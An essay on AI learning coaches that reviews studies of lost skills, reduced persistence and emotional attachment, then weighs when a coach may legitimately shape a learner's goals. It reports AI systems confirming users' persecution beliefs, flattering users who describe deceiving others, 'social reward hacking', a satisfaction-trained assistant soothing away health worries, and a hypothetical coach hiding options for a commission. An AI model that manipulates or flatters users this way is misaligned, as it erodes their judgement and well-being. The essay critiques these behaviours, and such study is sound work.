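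Relying on a calculator is harmless if the user will have it when she needs it, would notice an absurd answer, and doesn't need the skill to learn something else. Marit at 41 loses little by letting software convert units. At 12 she needs fractions to learn algebra, so letting software handle them could set her back a good deal.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with an open chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a guarded tutor that used the same GPT-4 model but gave teacher-designed hints and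 withheld answers, and the rest without AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Test grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the open chatbot as a crutch. The guarded tutor prevented nearly all of the harm, but its large advantage during practice produced no measurable gain on the test. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

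### Giving up sooner

AI help may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants answered fraction or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the solutions. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more questions, which they could skip without penalty.

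| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the effect is too high. Liu and colleagues removed people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice questions, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. When they screened everyone with a pretest instead, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and chance could explain the remaining difference in skipping.

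In the repeated experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent of the final questions right. Those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. The few who said they had not used the AI got 89 per cent, well above the control group. This suggests that more determined people chose to use the AI differently, so the comparison can't show that asking for hints protects anyone.

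These experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. People may skip a question out of irritation when they have just lost a tool that did the work in seconds and their pay doesn't depend on their answers, then behave as usual an hour later.

### Trials that found gains

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Randomly chosen groups could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, those groups scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time. Nobody broke the rules on the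 second test, but some students with AI access admitted doing so on the first, and leaving them out cuts the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. Probably fewer than ten had it do the writing. Graders rated the essays those students produced with AI 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the advantage was gone a week later, when the students wrote alone.

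Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other trials that tested students without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. One of these trials, which ran for eight weeks in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, found a gain of 0.26. In the Turkish trial, students who used the open chatbot scored 0.19 standard deviations lower, and those who used the guarded tutor scored 0.01 lower. The Turkish result is therefore at the unfavourable end of the range of results.

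The results for programming are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of students learning to code, not all of them randomised. The AI group did much better than the control group when it could keep using AI in the exam (g = 0.76), but there was no detectable difference when it couldn't (g = −0.06). Reviews that mix the two kinds of exam can badly overstate learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a 69-study meta-analysis that reported an average benefit of 0.7.

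Much of the disagreement between trials seems to come from whether the learner or the AI does the thinking. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave all AI users the same tool but steered some of them, at random, towards using it to learn. In four of the six, steering raised users' later scores without AI. In Akgun and Toker's seven-week study, *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), undergraduates who practised recalling the material at spaced intervals after the first lesson did better than those who studied with AI however they liked. These results favour a coach that gradually reduces its help and makes the learner produce something herself.

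These results don't show that people will use AI this way when left alone. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time available, so students had little to gain by finishing early, whereas a 15-year-old who finishes homework early can spend the extra time on their phone.

### What happens over years

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students in those ordinary conditions through 30 months of records, a much longer period than most studies cover. It compared changes in results between students who had started using AI and those who hadn't yet. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that the full loss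 on the monthly exams appeared within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 per cent respectively, but that loss took about two years to appear in full, so a one-semester trial would have missed most of it.

About 80 per cent of the AI users finished homework exceptionally fast with high marks, which suggests that they had AI do it. Most of the losses were in this group. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as before lost little. This fits the idea that missing practice caused the losses, but the students chose when to start using AI and how to use it. Losing interest in school might well lead a teenager both to begin copying homework and to do worse in exams.

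Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths program. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but ALEKS's graph problems require them to move things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. High-school students showed a similar fall, and ten-year-olds showed none. The fall disappeared in supervised placement tests.

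The odds of a correct answer to a word problem also fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems on the randomly assigned questions in the supervised tests. A student who would once have had a 70 per cent chance of answering a word problem correctly would now have about a 64 per cent chance. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be between 2 and 44 per cent. The data don't show which students used AI, so the case that AI caused the fall depends on how closely the pattern matches what AI use would produce.

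Marit at 41 instead risks losing a skill she already has. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several colonoscopy centres where AI had begun to help doctors spot precancerous growths. When doctors then worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced, though other things may also have changed in the meantime. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers learn from a draft because they can tell what is good about it.

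### Handing over judgement

It is usually sensible to rely on a good doctor's judgement. The doctor knows more about the illness, and the patient can ask for a second opinion and still decides which risks to accept. Marit has similar reason to rely on her coach when it tells her which certificate local employers require. She has much less reason to rely on it when she asks whether she would regret leaving her trade, because the answer depends on what she cares about. Signs that she had become dependent on its judgement would include believing false things because the coach confirmed them, disowning choices she made on its advice, and being unable to choose when it was unavailable.

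Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the first two of these signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They used software that analyses conversations without showing anyone the raw text, and it rated each conversation on three measures:

- Reality distortion potential is the chance that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. In some conversations the assistant told people that their theories about being persecuted were "CONFIRMED".
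- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user lets the assistant make moral or personal judgements, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over a decision or act that expresses their values. Some people asked for message after message to send to someone they were dating and appeared to send them word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, topics a career coach would often have to discuss.

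A low rate per conversation can still matter over decades. If each of Marit's roughly 4,500 conversations with her coach had a one in a thousand chance of being severe, she would have four or five severe ones, on average, by the age of 41. But the risk isn't evenly spread, because these patterns were more common when users were vulnerable or treated the assistant as an authority. A few learners might have dozens of severe conversations while most never have one.

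Sharma and colleagues measured potential harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what a person believed beforehand or did afterwards. They did find some people who regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They could not link one person's conversations over time, so the study can't show anyone becoming dependent.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment on any of the three measures received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A coach trained on such ratings could therefore learn to take over people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model built to score possible replies during training and favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. However, users who approve of these conversations at the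 time aren't necessarily mistaken, because some people want to be told what to do and may be content with that later.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters.

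They also distinguish disempowerment from losing a skill and from deferring to others. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on her values, and children reasonably defer to their parents. By this standard, Marit could let the coach plan her revision timetable for 30 years without harm.

Checking whether a claim is true does involve judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a four-week study in which people judged news items before, during and after talking to an AI. They did better with its help. But their unaided accuracy on new items immediately after talking to the AI fell by about 7.7 percentage points with each step of the study, while their accuracy before talking to it fell by 3.5 points. Tiredness late in a session could explain part of the difference.

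### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is especially hard to spot in personal advice, because there is rarely a correct answer to check the advice against. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

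Those experiments measured reactions to brief exchanges with 2025 models. Newer models may flatter less, but even a weaker effect in the same direction would be a concern for a coach. Suppose Elin quarrels with her music teacher. The coach hears only her account. If it agrees that the teacher is unfair, she may leave the one adult who would have told her to practise more, and she will then have one fewer person to disagree with the coach. No study has followed this over years, and a friend who always takes her side could have the same effect.

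### Attachment without much benefit

People miss good teachers, so missing a coach is not in itself a disorder. Attachment to a coach becomes a problem when someone keeps wanting the conversations despite enjoying them less and gaining little from them, or when the conversations replace time with other people. Psychologists distinguish between wanting something and liking it, and people with addictions can want something without liking it.

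*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction, and randomly assigned each person to one of five settings. These ranged from cold and formal to a setting in which the model joked, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to build a relationship.

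In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet over the month, people who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and nearly 3 points more reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. This sadness grew over the weeks, while people felt less understood. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

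Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth rather than in the warmest version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly warm on the same scale. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, although it had only four weeks of conversations to remember.

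A trial of the well-being app Flourish seems to point the other way. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to get access to the app for six weeks or to wait. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel, chats briefly with them and suggests activities such as writing a journal or paying someone a compliment. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33), a greater sense of belonging, more resilience and less loneliness than the waiting group. These differences were small, and several were barely statistically significant. Depression, anxiety, stress and confidence in academic ability did not change detectably.

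The most obvious explanation for the difference is that Sunnie's conversations were meant to get students to go and do something, often with other people, whereas the relationship-seeking model encouraged more conversation with itself. Students also spent only about 5 to 20 minutes a week on Flourish, compared with 25 to 50 minutes in the British trial.

The trials' design could also explain some of it. Students who know they have received a well-being app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, and comparing them with a waiting group doesn't control for this. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. In the British trial, people knew they were talking to an AI whichever version they had, and some spent the month discussing policy.

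The two results are compatible, because Cachia and colleagues did not include attachment to Sunnie among their outcomes, so students could have felt better and also grown attached. It matters more for a coach that warmth and benefit can vary independently. If Marit is lonely after the plant closes, a coach that suggests calling two former colleagues may do her more good than one that keeps her talking, even if she would rate the longer conversation higher.

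### How the three could reinforce one another

Over years, these forms of dependence could reinforce each other. Suppose Marit lets the coach choose her courses because it is quicker. She gets less practice at choosing, feels less sure of her own choices and asks the coach more often, including about things she used to decide alone. As she confides in it more, she becomes more attached to it and less inclined to decide anything without it.

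| Link | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI reduces practice | Homework records over 30 months; ALEKS data over ten years | Observed for schoolwork, not for personal decisions |
| Less practice weakens unaided performance | Trials lasting from minutes to weeks, with mixed results | Measured when AI supplies answers |
| Less practice at deciding lowers confidence | No direct test, and some evidence against it | Conjecture |
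| Lower confidence increases reliance | A survey taken at one time | Conjecture |
| Confiding in AI increases reliance | One trial of four weeks | Measured |

The link through confidence is the weakest. The Turkish students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, while the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's trial felt no more or less skilled after using it. Sycophantic advice made people surer of themselves. AI may therefore inflate confidence in the short run, which would lead a learner to skip practice she thinks she doesn't need. Her confidence might collapse later, when she first has to manage alone, but nobody has tested this.

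A 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues gives some support for the next link, from self-doubt to reliance on AI. Workers who trusted their own ability reported thinking more critically when they used AI, while those who trusted the AI reported thinking less critically. A survey can't show whether doubt leads to reliance or reliance leads to doubt.

Liu and colleagues suggest a loop that can start without a fall in confidence. After AI has finished a task in seconds, working alone feels slow. This makes it more tempting to ask AI again, which makes unaided work feel slower still. They offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

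Even if the loop exists, it might level off. Suppose Marit hands over 10 more of every 100 decisions this year, and each extra decision leads to half of another one the following year. The total goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and never passes 20. If each one leads to 0.9 of another, the total is 27 after three years and 88 after twenty. Nobody has estimated this ratio for any coach, and a trial lasting a few weeks would be too short to measure much beyond the first step. For some learners it may be negative. If the coach asks Marit to choose first and then questions her choice, she gets more practice at deciding and may need to ask less.

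## When shaping a person's goals is legitimate

Teachers are supposed to change what people want. Most music teachers would be disappointed if a pupil learned some facts but left with exactly the tastes she came with. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the economist John Quiggin call this kind of change transformative education. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center argues that college should be designed to help students revise the frameworks through which they understand the world, and that this can lead to new values. So influencing a learner's goals isn't wrong in itself. Some other difference must explain why a teacher may awaken an interest in chemistry but a coach may not steer a learner into accountancy for a commission.

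Philosophers have looked for the difference in what the person asked for beforehand, in what she thinks afterwards, and in how the change came about. These cases make trouble for each answer:

- Alice, an example from Carroll and colleagues, has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.
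- Derek is the would-be poet from the section on rewards, who would dislike the life he wants. So far he has done nothing about his ambition, and his assistant could motivate him.
- Elin's coach moves her from music to accountancy by what it puts on her lists. She becomes an accountant and is glad.

### What the earlier self asked for

The argument from consent has two premises and a conclusion:

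1. An adult has authority over her own life.
2. She can use that authority in advance, as she does when she signs a contract.
3. A coach may therefore change her goals, or hold her to them, in the way she asked it to.

On this view, the assistant may refuse Alice fast food, and it may push Derek into poetry if he asks it to. The coach wrongs Elin because she didn't ask for anything like that.

The second premise is the weak one. In *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, Millum gives the example of Amitabh, who refused to lend his pen yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. If he agrees today, borrowing the pen is permissible, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. By the same reasoning, Alice's current wish for a burger takes priority over her earlier decision to give them up.

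The usual reply is the story of Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged them to let him go to the Sirens. Jon Elster used it in a 1979 book as the model of binding oneself in advance. The sailors are right to ignore Ulysses because he foresaw the state he would be in and said that his words in that state wouldn't count. This reasoning applies to a craving at eleven at night, but not to an Alice who has seen her doctor, learned that her condition has cleared up, and reconsidered over two months. She didn't distinguish between the two cases in her original instruction. A coach could ask at the outset what would count as a real change of mind, such as the same request repeated two days later, and then abide by the answer.

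People may also be unable to consent to something they can't imagine. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one will permanently change what you care about. If your decision depends on what the new life would be like for you, you lack the information you need. Paul thinks going to college, becoming a lawyer and having a child can all be like this. If so, Marit's decision at 41 to become a teacher is partly a guess, and so is her consent to a coach's help.

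*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) replies that new experiences resemble old ones, which often gives people enough partial knowledge to choose rationally. That seems right for Marit, who has trained apprentices for years. It is less convincing for a 16-year-old choosing between lives she has only read about. Paul answers that other people's reports can't tell you what the experience will be like for you. She suggests choosing for the sake of discovery, because you want to find out who you would become. A coach can honestly offer that choice as long as it doesn't also promise happiness.

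### What the later self approves

The second test assumes that people judge a life best after living it. By this test, Elin's coach did nothing wrong if she approves of the change once it has happened. Derek's assistant acted wrongly, because he ends up averse to the life it encouraged.

A person's later approval may not justify a coach's influence, because the coach can produce that approval. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, developers trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and genuinely feels fine about it. Paul's vampires are just as enthusiastic about their new lives, but the bite may have altered their desires.

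Even when nobody has manipulated a person's approval, it can fail to show whether shaping their goals was legitimate. A common standard holds that a policy should make people better off by their own judgment. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that this standard may give no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Elin is glad to be an accountant, but she would also have been glad to be a musician if she had become one.

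Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) tries to give every self a say. He proposes that a person facing such a decision rate each possible future by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves in that future would rate it. The ten-term figures from the section on rewards show how this works, if for simplicity only the Elin at the start and the Elin at the end count. Music scored 40 with both, while steering scored −20 with the first and 70 with the last. If the first Elin gets a share w of the weight, steering scores:

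−20w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 90w

This is more than 40 only if w is below one third. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides the outcome.

This sum again assumes that both sets of scores share a scale. Pettigrew replies that people's values rarely all change at once, so the comparisons that stay the same can fix a common scale. A harder objection to answer is that the accountant exists only because the coach created her, so counting her lets the coach create its own supporters. Pettigrew, though, is writing about a person deciding for herself. Elin may give her possible future selves a lot of weight if she wishes, but it doesn't follow that a coach may choose the weights for her.

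A different repair is to ask for approval after full disclosure, so that the test depends on how the person's goals changed as well as on her verdict on the change. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman argued that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to how it came about. Suppose Elin learns at 30 that her coach left music colleges off its lists for two years. Her earlier contentment counts for much less if she is angry and for more if she doesn't mind, though the steering may also be why she doesn't mind.

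### How the change came about

According to the third test, a coach may change someone's goals by giving her reasons she can examine and reject, but not by deceiving her, pressuring her or hiding options from her. One premise is that it matters how a person acquires a new value. The other is that reasons let her decide whether to acquire it, while the other methods work only if she doesn't notice them or can't resist them.

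Millum contrasts two ways of putting a man off whisky: hypnotising him without his consent, and telling him about the evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. Both may leave him with the same aversion, but only the hypnotist wrongs him, because of the method used.

This is why the mathematical models could not settle the question. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Most readers think the system should not show them to him. But the same influence can seem desirable if the system instead introduces Bob to opera, which he expects to hate but would come to love, even though every number in the model stays the same. The numbers measure how much Bob likes the result before and after he changes, but not how the change happens.

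*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and dozens of colleagues, also separates rational persuasion from manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. Sharma and colleagues go further. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead him about the forest. It could also pressure him into ranking jobs above wildlife, or the reverse, without misleading him about the facts.

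| What happens | Did the person ask for it? | Does the person approve later? | Could the person examine the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's assistant refuses her fast food | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, the rule was hers |
| Alice's assistant soothes away her worries | No | Yes | No |
| Derek asks for encouragement and gets it, with an honest warning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elin's coach hides music from her lists | No | Yes | No |
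| A student takes a music class in order to love music | Yes | Usually | Only in part |

The third test gives the most plausible results for Alice and Elin. It also permits Derek to become an unhappy poet, which seems acceptable for an adult who understands what he is choosing, although a friend might decline to help.

The music student is the hardest case for this test because she can't yet see the reason for what she is doing. She is a central example in Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018). In the chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that people often pursue a value before they can fully grasp it, knowing their grasp is defective and wanting to improve it. A learner's present desires don't fully explain why she perseveres, since she is trying to acquire desires she lacks. Another chapter, *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out the puzzle behind this. If my new values are continuous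 with my old ones, I haven't really changed, and if they aren't, it is hard to see how the change could be my own doing. Callard's solution is that the learner takes guidance from the person she is trying to become.

A review of the book, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's learners are strangely joyless, because they respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Real music students usually like some music already. But this criticism leaves intact the distinction a coach needs, which *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) draws between a change that is someone's own work and one that is done to her. A student who struggles through string quartets, argues with her teacher and keeps coming back is doing much of the work herself. Elin did none of it, because she didn't know anything was happening.

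In a passage that DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes, Callard also writes that at some point it becomes appropriate for others to tell a learner to try harder or to give up, provided that they have the relevant expertise and know the learner well. An AI coach with years of records could claim to know the learner well, but its expertise in judging whether someone will ever love chamber music is much more doubtful.

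The process test can also miss influence that builds up over many conversations. A coach could give Elin a true and relevant reason for accountancy every week for three years and never mention a reason for music. Each conversation would pass the test, so an examiner would have to look at the whole sequence, including what the coach left out. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the British trial of warm and cold models, made a related argument with Gabriel and three others in 2025. They proposed a standard called socioaffective alignment, which concerns how an AI behaves within a relationship in which the user's preferences are developing. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that bring the system short-term rewards but harm the user's well-being. The proposal identifies tensions, such as the one between present and long-term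 interests, but gives no rule for resolving them.

### Wanting less because less is available

All three tests concern what the coach did, but narrow circumstances can shape a person's goals before any coach arrives. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. He distinguished the fox, whose taste changes without his noticing why, from someone who deliberately learns to be content with what they can have.

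In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor part of southern India who had too little food and no reliable clean water, and who had not seen their situation as wrong until a government programme encouraged them to. She argued that when people lower their wishes to match their prospects, their satisfaction doesn't show that they have enough. She concluded that political decisions need an outside standard, and proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, in areas including health, education, work and political life.

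The natural objection is that this insults the people it is meant to help. Serene Khader pointed out in 2011 that many people who accept bad terms know what they are missing and are making the best bargain they can. Nussbaum replies that her list concerns opportunities, so a woman who could eat well may still choose to fast.

Suppose Elin's family is poor and she says that university isn't for people like her. Under the consent test, a coach would take her at her word. A coach that followed Nussbaum might first ask whether she would go if somebody paid the fees. If she says yes, the obstacle is money, and the coach can look for a bursary. If she says no, a day at a university would test her answer better than another question, because she may never have seen what she is turning down. After the visit, the coach should believe her. Accepting her first statement is riskier if the coach is biased,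 since the language models that suggested less ambitious goals to low-income students would have agreed with her at once.

### A child, a student and an adult

In 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". As Millum reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

1. Adults have the right to make certain choices for themselves, such as their religion and their work.
2. Children can't make these choices yet, but normally will have the same right when they grow up.
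3. Others can violate such a right in advance. Someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate its future right to walk down the pavement.
4. Adults therefore hold these rights in trust for the child and must not close off the choices now.

The standard test case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, sees it as a case about a 15-year-old who had no right to decide about her education.

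Millum thinks the comparison with the baby misleads, because a baby already has a right to keep its legs. He also shows that a right to as many options as possible would forbid choices that don't seem to wrong the child. If a father declines to have his daughter baptised, she can never join a sect that admits only people baptised in infancy. If a mother takes a job in another city, her son may lose his music lessons. A defender could claim only a right to a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that plausible, but then we can't tell from the phrase "open future" which options matter. In *No right to an open future*, he later concluded that the child's interests and other, less controversial rights can support whatever is sound in such claims.

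Millum also points out the gap that matters most for a coach. An adult's rights don't forbid other people from influencing her preferences, so nobody can violate those rights in advance by influencing a child's. A coach could leave every option open to Marit at 12 and still change which one she wants, without violating Feinberg's right. It also isn't enough, to make the coach's influence legitimate, that she ends up living by values she endorses. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that Amish parents want exactly that for their children.

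At 12, then, much depends on who is influencing the child. In *Special Agents*, Noggle (2002) notes that the parent-child relationship would be oppressive if imposed on adults, and lists the duties it carries, starting with promoting the child's interests. A company that runs a coach takes on few of those duties, so it has a weak claim to a parent's authority. It can act for the parents and the school within limits they set. When they disagree with each other, or with Marit, the coach shouldn't quietly take a side. Millum discusses a child of atheists who wants to attend a church meeting, and suggests that her present wishes deserve some respect as well as her future ones. Similarly, if Marit's parents want her in the family shop and she asks what engineers do, the coach should answer her.

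It is harder to justify overruling Elin at 16. The usual view is that adults may overrule children because children can't yet reason well. *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) cites psychological research finding that after age 12, reasoning varies enormously and age explains little of the variation. A standard of reasoning high enough to exclude most 16-year-olds would also exclude many adults. But if society lowered it, schools would lose their authority over teenagers long before those teenagers finished their education.

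Franklin-Hall's solution is that a person's stage of life matters in itself. Restrictions on an adult interrupt a life she has already built out of her work, family and projects, while those on a teenager delay the start of one. If everybody knows that the teenager's restrictions will end in a few years, they don't deny that her life is her own. This would let a school, and a coach acting for it, insist that Elin keep up her maths, but only until she came of age. It would not let the coach choose her career.

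As Franklin-Hall recognises, the argument works less well for someone like Elin, because professional musicians often have to start before adulthood. If a coach told her to keep her options open and audition later, she might lose the one option she cares about.

By 41, Marit has the kind of life that Franklin-Hall argues should be protected. Feinberg held that others may not force an adult to give up something she wants now to protect her future freedom. He did allow people to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that he doesn't know is about to collapse, because the man has no wish to fall in the river. Similarly, if Marit is about to pay for a certificate that no local employer recognises, her coach may interrupt to tell her so, but must then leave the decision to her.

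A person may also ask a coach to pressure her to keep to a goal. For example, a woman who enrols on a teaching course might tell the coach not to let her quit before Christmas. If she wants to quit in November, the coach can remind her of that request, ask what has changed and suggest waiting a week. It shouldn't refuse to help her withdraw, hide the form or try to make her ashamed, because asking for help in keeping to a plan doesn't mean giving up the right to abandon it.

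### Whether a coach can be neutral

A provider might hope to avoid these questions by building a neutral coach. Feinberg describes a similar ideal for the state, which would let the largest and most random assortment of influences act on a child without favouring any.

In practice a coach can't do this. Elin asks for careers and expects about five, so the coach has to leave out hundreds. Choosing at random would treat careers fairly, but it would serve Elin badly. If 60 careers would suit her and each list names five of them at random, any one career has a 1 in 12 chance of appearing on a list. After ten lists, there is still a 42 per cent chance that she has not seen it. Somebody would also have to decide which 60 careers went into the draw. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because it leaves her with the influences she already has, such as her family's expectations and whatever her friends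 are doing.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. Their example was a cafeteria, which has to put some food first and will sell more of it. They concluded that the manager may as well arrange the food so that people choose better, as long as they stay free to take something else. Critics reply that this permits too much, since a manager can always claim to know what is better. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make every amount or kind of it equally acceptable.

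A coach can still be impartial in a narrower sense. Its provider can make sure it earns the same whichever option Elin picks. The coach can also tell her how it chose the options, offer a longer list, and include a few that don't fit her record. Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, and count it as a failure when an assistant unduly favours one over the others. This rules out the hidden commission but doesn't settle how far a coach should weigh society's need for nurses against Elin's wish to play the cello.

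A learner will eventually ask her coach what it thinks she should do. If it refuses to answer, she will probably ask somebody else, who may know less about her and care more about the result. If it answers, it can give its reasons, say which of them depend on guesses about what she values, and make the best case for the option it didn't choose, so that she can challenge its advice.

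## Testing, design rules and law

Marit can challenge a piece of advice when she hears it, but she can't tell how ten years of advice have changed her, because she doesn't know what she would otherwise have wanted or been able to do. Researchers can't find out just by asking her. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies of logical reasoning with 698 participants, in which people were more accurate with AI help but substantially overestimated how well they had done. Researchers need a comparison group and tests without the coach, as in the shorter trials, but over years.

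### Measuring change over years

A regular test without the coach is the most direct check on dependence. Twice a year, Marit could diagnose a few unfamiliar faults alone, then choose between two invented job offers and explain her choice. Khan Academy's *New! Khanmigo's 'Testing Mode'* describes a setting that already turns the tutor off during assessments. The tests should come some time after the coaching, because its benefits can fade. Hardman's *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates* describes a 2026 experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which talking to an AI corrected people's false beliefs better than a textbook explanation did, but the advantage had disappeared two months later.

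Outages provide such tests by accident. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-service workers who had an AI assistant. During outages, the workers still did better than before they had used it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely did best. The paper attributes this to customers' immediate responses to each suggestion, which showed the workers what worked. A learner who accepts an AI's account of how circuits behave gets no such immediate feedback.

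People may not try hard on a test of this kind when nothing depends on the result. The test also has to change as the trade changes over decades, so Marit's scores at 41 are hard to compare with her scores at 25. And she might pass every test but still never make a decision at home without the coach.

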